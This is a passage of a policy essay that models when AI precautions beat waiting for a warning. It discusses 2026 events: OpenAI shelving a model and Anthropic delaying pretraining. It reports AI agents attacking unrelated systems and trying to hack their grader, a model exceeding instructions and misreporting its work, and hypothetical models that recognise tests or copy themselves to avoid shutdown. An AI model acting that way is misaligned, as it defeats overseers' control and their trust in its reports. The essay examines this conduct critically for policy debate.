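The probability of catastrophe affects the decision most when it is low. The sceptics in the 2023 study, whose median estimate was 0.12 percent, should not take the 2-unit precaution, however unlikely a warning is. Among people who put the probability at 5 percent or more, those whose estimates differ by a factor of four could all reasonably wait if they were 95 percent sure of a usable warning, and all reasonably act if they were only 50 percent sure. Their dispute is mainly about whether warnings will come in time and whether anybody will heed them.

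A larger catastrophe also raises the value of r above which waiting is better. If the loss is 1,000 units, r has to be above 0.96. This calculation keeps what is right in Taleb and colleagues' argument without treating any loss as infinite. A less effective precaution lowers the threshold. If the precaution only halves the risk, perhaps because other countries ignore it, waiting is better whenever r is above about 0.21.

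False alarms make waiting less attractive. Let f be the chance that people see a warning and take the precaution when no catastrophe was coming. That adds 0.95 × 2 × f to the average cost, so waiting costs

5 − 4.9r + 1.9f

If f is 20 percent, r has to be above 69 percent instead of 61 percent. A more sensitive alarm would raise r by catching more real dangers, but it would also raise f by going off more often by mistake. On these figures, it is an improvement as long as each percentage point added to r adds less than about 2.6 points to f.

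False alarms can do more damage through lost trust than through wasted precautions. Suppose a warning has a 90 percent chance of coming in time and people have an 80 percent chance of heeding it. Then r is 0.72, and the expected loss from waiting is about 1.5, less than from acting now. If a false alarm rate of 20 percent wearies people until they heed only 60 percent of real warnings, r falls to 0.54 and the expected loss from waiting rises to about 2.7. Acting now can also erode trust, because in 95 cases out of 100 there was no catastrophe to prevent, and the public may well conclude that the precaution was a false alarm.

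The calculation also supports Casper and colleagues' case for process rules. If r is 0.5, waiting costs 2.55 units, and acting now is better. If rules requiring incident reports and outside inspections raised r to 0.7, waiting would cost 1.57. Adopting the rules and then waiting would be the best policy if the rules cost less than 0.43 units, about a fifth of the cost of the full precaution.

### Whether people heed warnings about AI

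Amodei thinks there has already been one usable warning. He describes an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading them. Nobody was hurt, and the damage was small. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable but no better aligned swarm could take over the entire internet. He urges every company to act as though the incident had been its own.

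Governments may respond too slowly to prevent a disaster, even with warning. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. If a government needs two years to pass a law, a warning one year before a disaster comes too late for it to legislate.

Some AI workers want governments to prepare ways to slow AI development before there is a warning of catastrophe. In the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies wrote that society "may need the option to buy time". They said the world lacked the tools to slow AI development everywhere at once, and that each company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. People could sign the statement without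 believing a catastrophe was likely, since a way to slow down would make any later warning more useful.

### Two companies that acted without a catastrophe

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) attributes the news to the Wall Street Journal, which reported that the company's own researchers had raised concerns. The tests showed that the model could go beyond a user's instructions and then fail to report accurately what it had done, according to IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026). OpenAI confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026).

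OpenAI acted on indirect evidence, and nobody will learn whether that model would have done serious harm. The tests had found that it exceeded its instructions and misreported its work, which also matters in ordinary use. A company has commercial reasons not to sell such an agent, so the decision is weak evidence of what OpenAI would do about a danger that customers could not see.

Anthropic acted on even less evidence when it delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei announced the delay in November 2026, writing that the company wanted better alignment and security than it had, and that no incident or suspected incident had prompted the decision (reproduced in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). The company will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research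 on making AI more capable.

Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland (2026), a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, since Anthropic's other research continues. Both could be right, because Amodei was considering how much the delay might set back his company, while Lifland was considering how much it would benefit everyone else. A precaution can therefore be a large sacrifice for the company that takes it and still add very little safety.

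Lifland had a higher opinion of the 14-day wait. He estimated that it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept to it. He believes that making superintelligence safe will take many years, and wants companies to pause such research as soon as possible while governments negotiate. The mathematician Olle Häggström is more critical. Häggström (2026), *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving towards the Grand Canyon in thick fog at 90 kilometres an hour, and says that Amodei is offering to slow to 85.

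The two critics show that the decision does not settle how much precaution is enough, but the decision does refute the idea that AI companies will never slow down until something terrible happens. Delaying may hurt Anthropic less than it seems. Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that many people have joined the company because of its responsible practices, and a well-publicized delay may attract more.

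### Saying in advance what would change the decision

People who decide what counts as a warning only after seeing the evidence can explain almost anything away. A company with a valuable model ready for release can dismiss a bad test result as a fluke, and someone who wants AI development to stop can treat a good result as proof that the model recognized the test. Both would find this harder if they had written down beforehand which results would make them act.

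Suppose a company promises not to release an agent unless it is 95% confident that the agent takes unauthorized actions in fewer than 1 in 1,000 tasks of a certain kind. By the rule of three, it needs about 3,000 independent trials without any such action. Fixing that number in advance prevents the company from stopping early after a lucky run. It should also say what it will do if the agent seems to recognize the tests, because 3,000 good results might then be very weak evidence of how the agent behaves outside them.

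Companies have begun making promises of this kind. Bengio and colleagues count 12 that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, describing how they would manage risks as their models became more capable. But Casper and Mindermann note that some companies have revised their frameworks after a model crossed one of the thresholds. A revision can be justified, since an early threshold may turn out to be wrong. Still, a threshold that a company can move on the day it is reached adds little to r. It would add more if an outside body had to approve the change. Amodei proposes giving government the power to block the training or release of models that pose an unacceptable risk.

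The wording of a commitment also matters. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but he does not say what observation would persuade it. *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic has committed to extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. This commitment has a date, but Anthropic still judges its own progress.

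Lifland doubts that thresholds based on a model's capabilities are the best trigger, because the science of risk assessment is too immature to prevent disputes over whether a model has crossed one. He would rather limit the computing power that companies use for AI research. Inspectors can measure computing power much more easily than deceptiveness, but computing power is only loosely related to danger. So a government may have to choose between a trigger that is easy to check and one that is more closely related to the danger. A fixed waiting period for every new model avoids this choice and gives people time to notice a warning.

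Triggers can also show how far apart two sides are. If testers found that leading models could copy themselves and avoid shutdown, the sceptics in the 2023 study would raise their estimate only to 1 percent. At the costs used above, that is still too low to justify the precaution, though they might accept one that cost half a unit. A negotiator would do better to ask which cheaper measure they would accept after such a finding than to argue about the probability.

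Restrictions also need conditions for ending, or people who expect to lose by them will assume they are permanent. At the 2025 Asilomar conference, the scientists who opposed creating mirror life said they would drop their objection if research convincingly showed it was safe. For AI, the worried participants in the 2023 study said that a widely accepted theoretical solution to alignment would lower their estimate of the risk from 20 percent to 2 percent. At 2 percent, the precaution would cause as much loss as it prevents on average, so they would no longer have a reason to insist on it.
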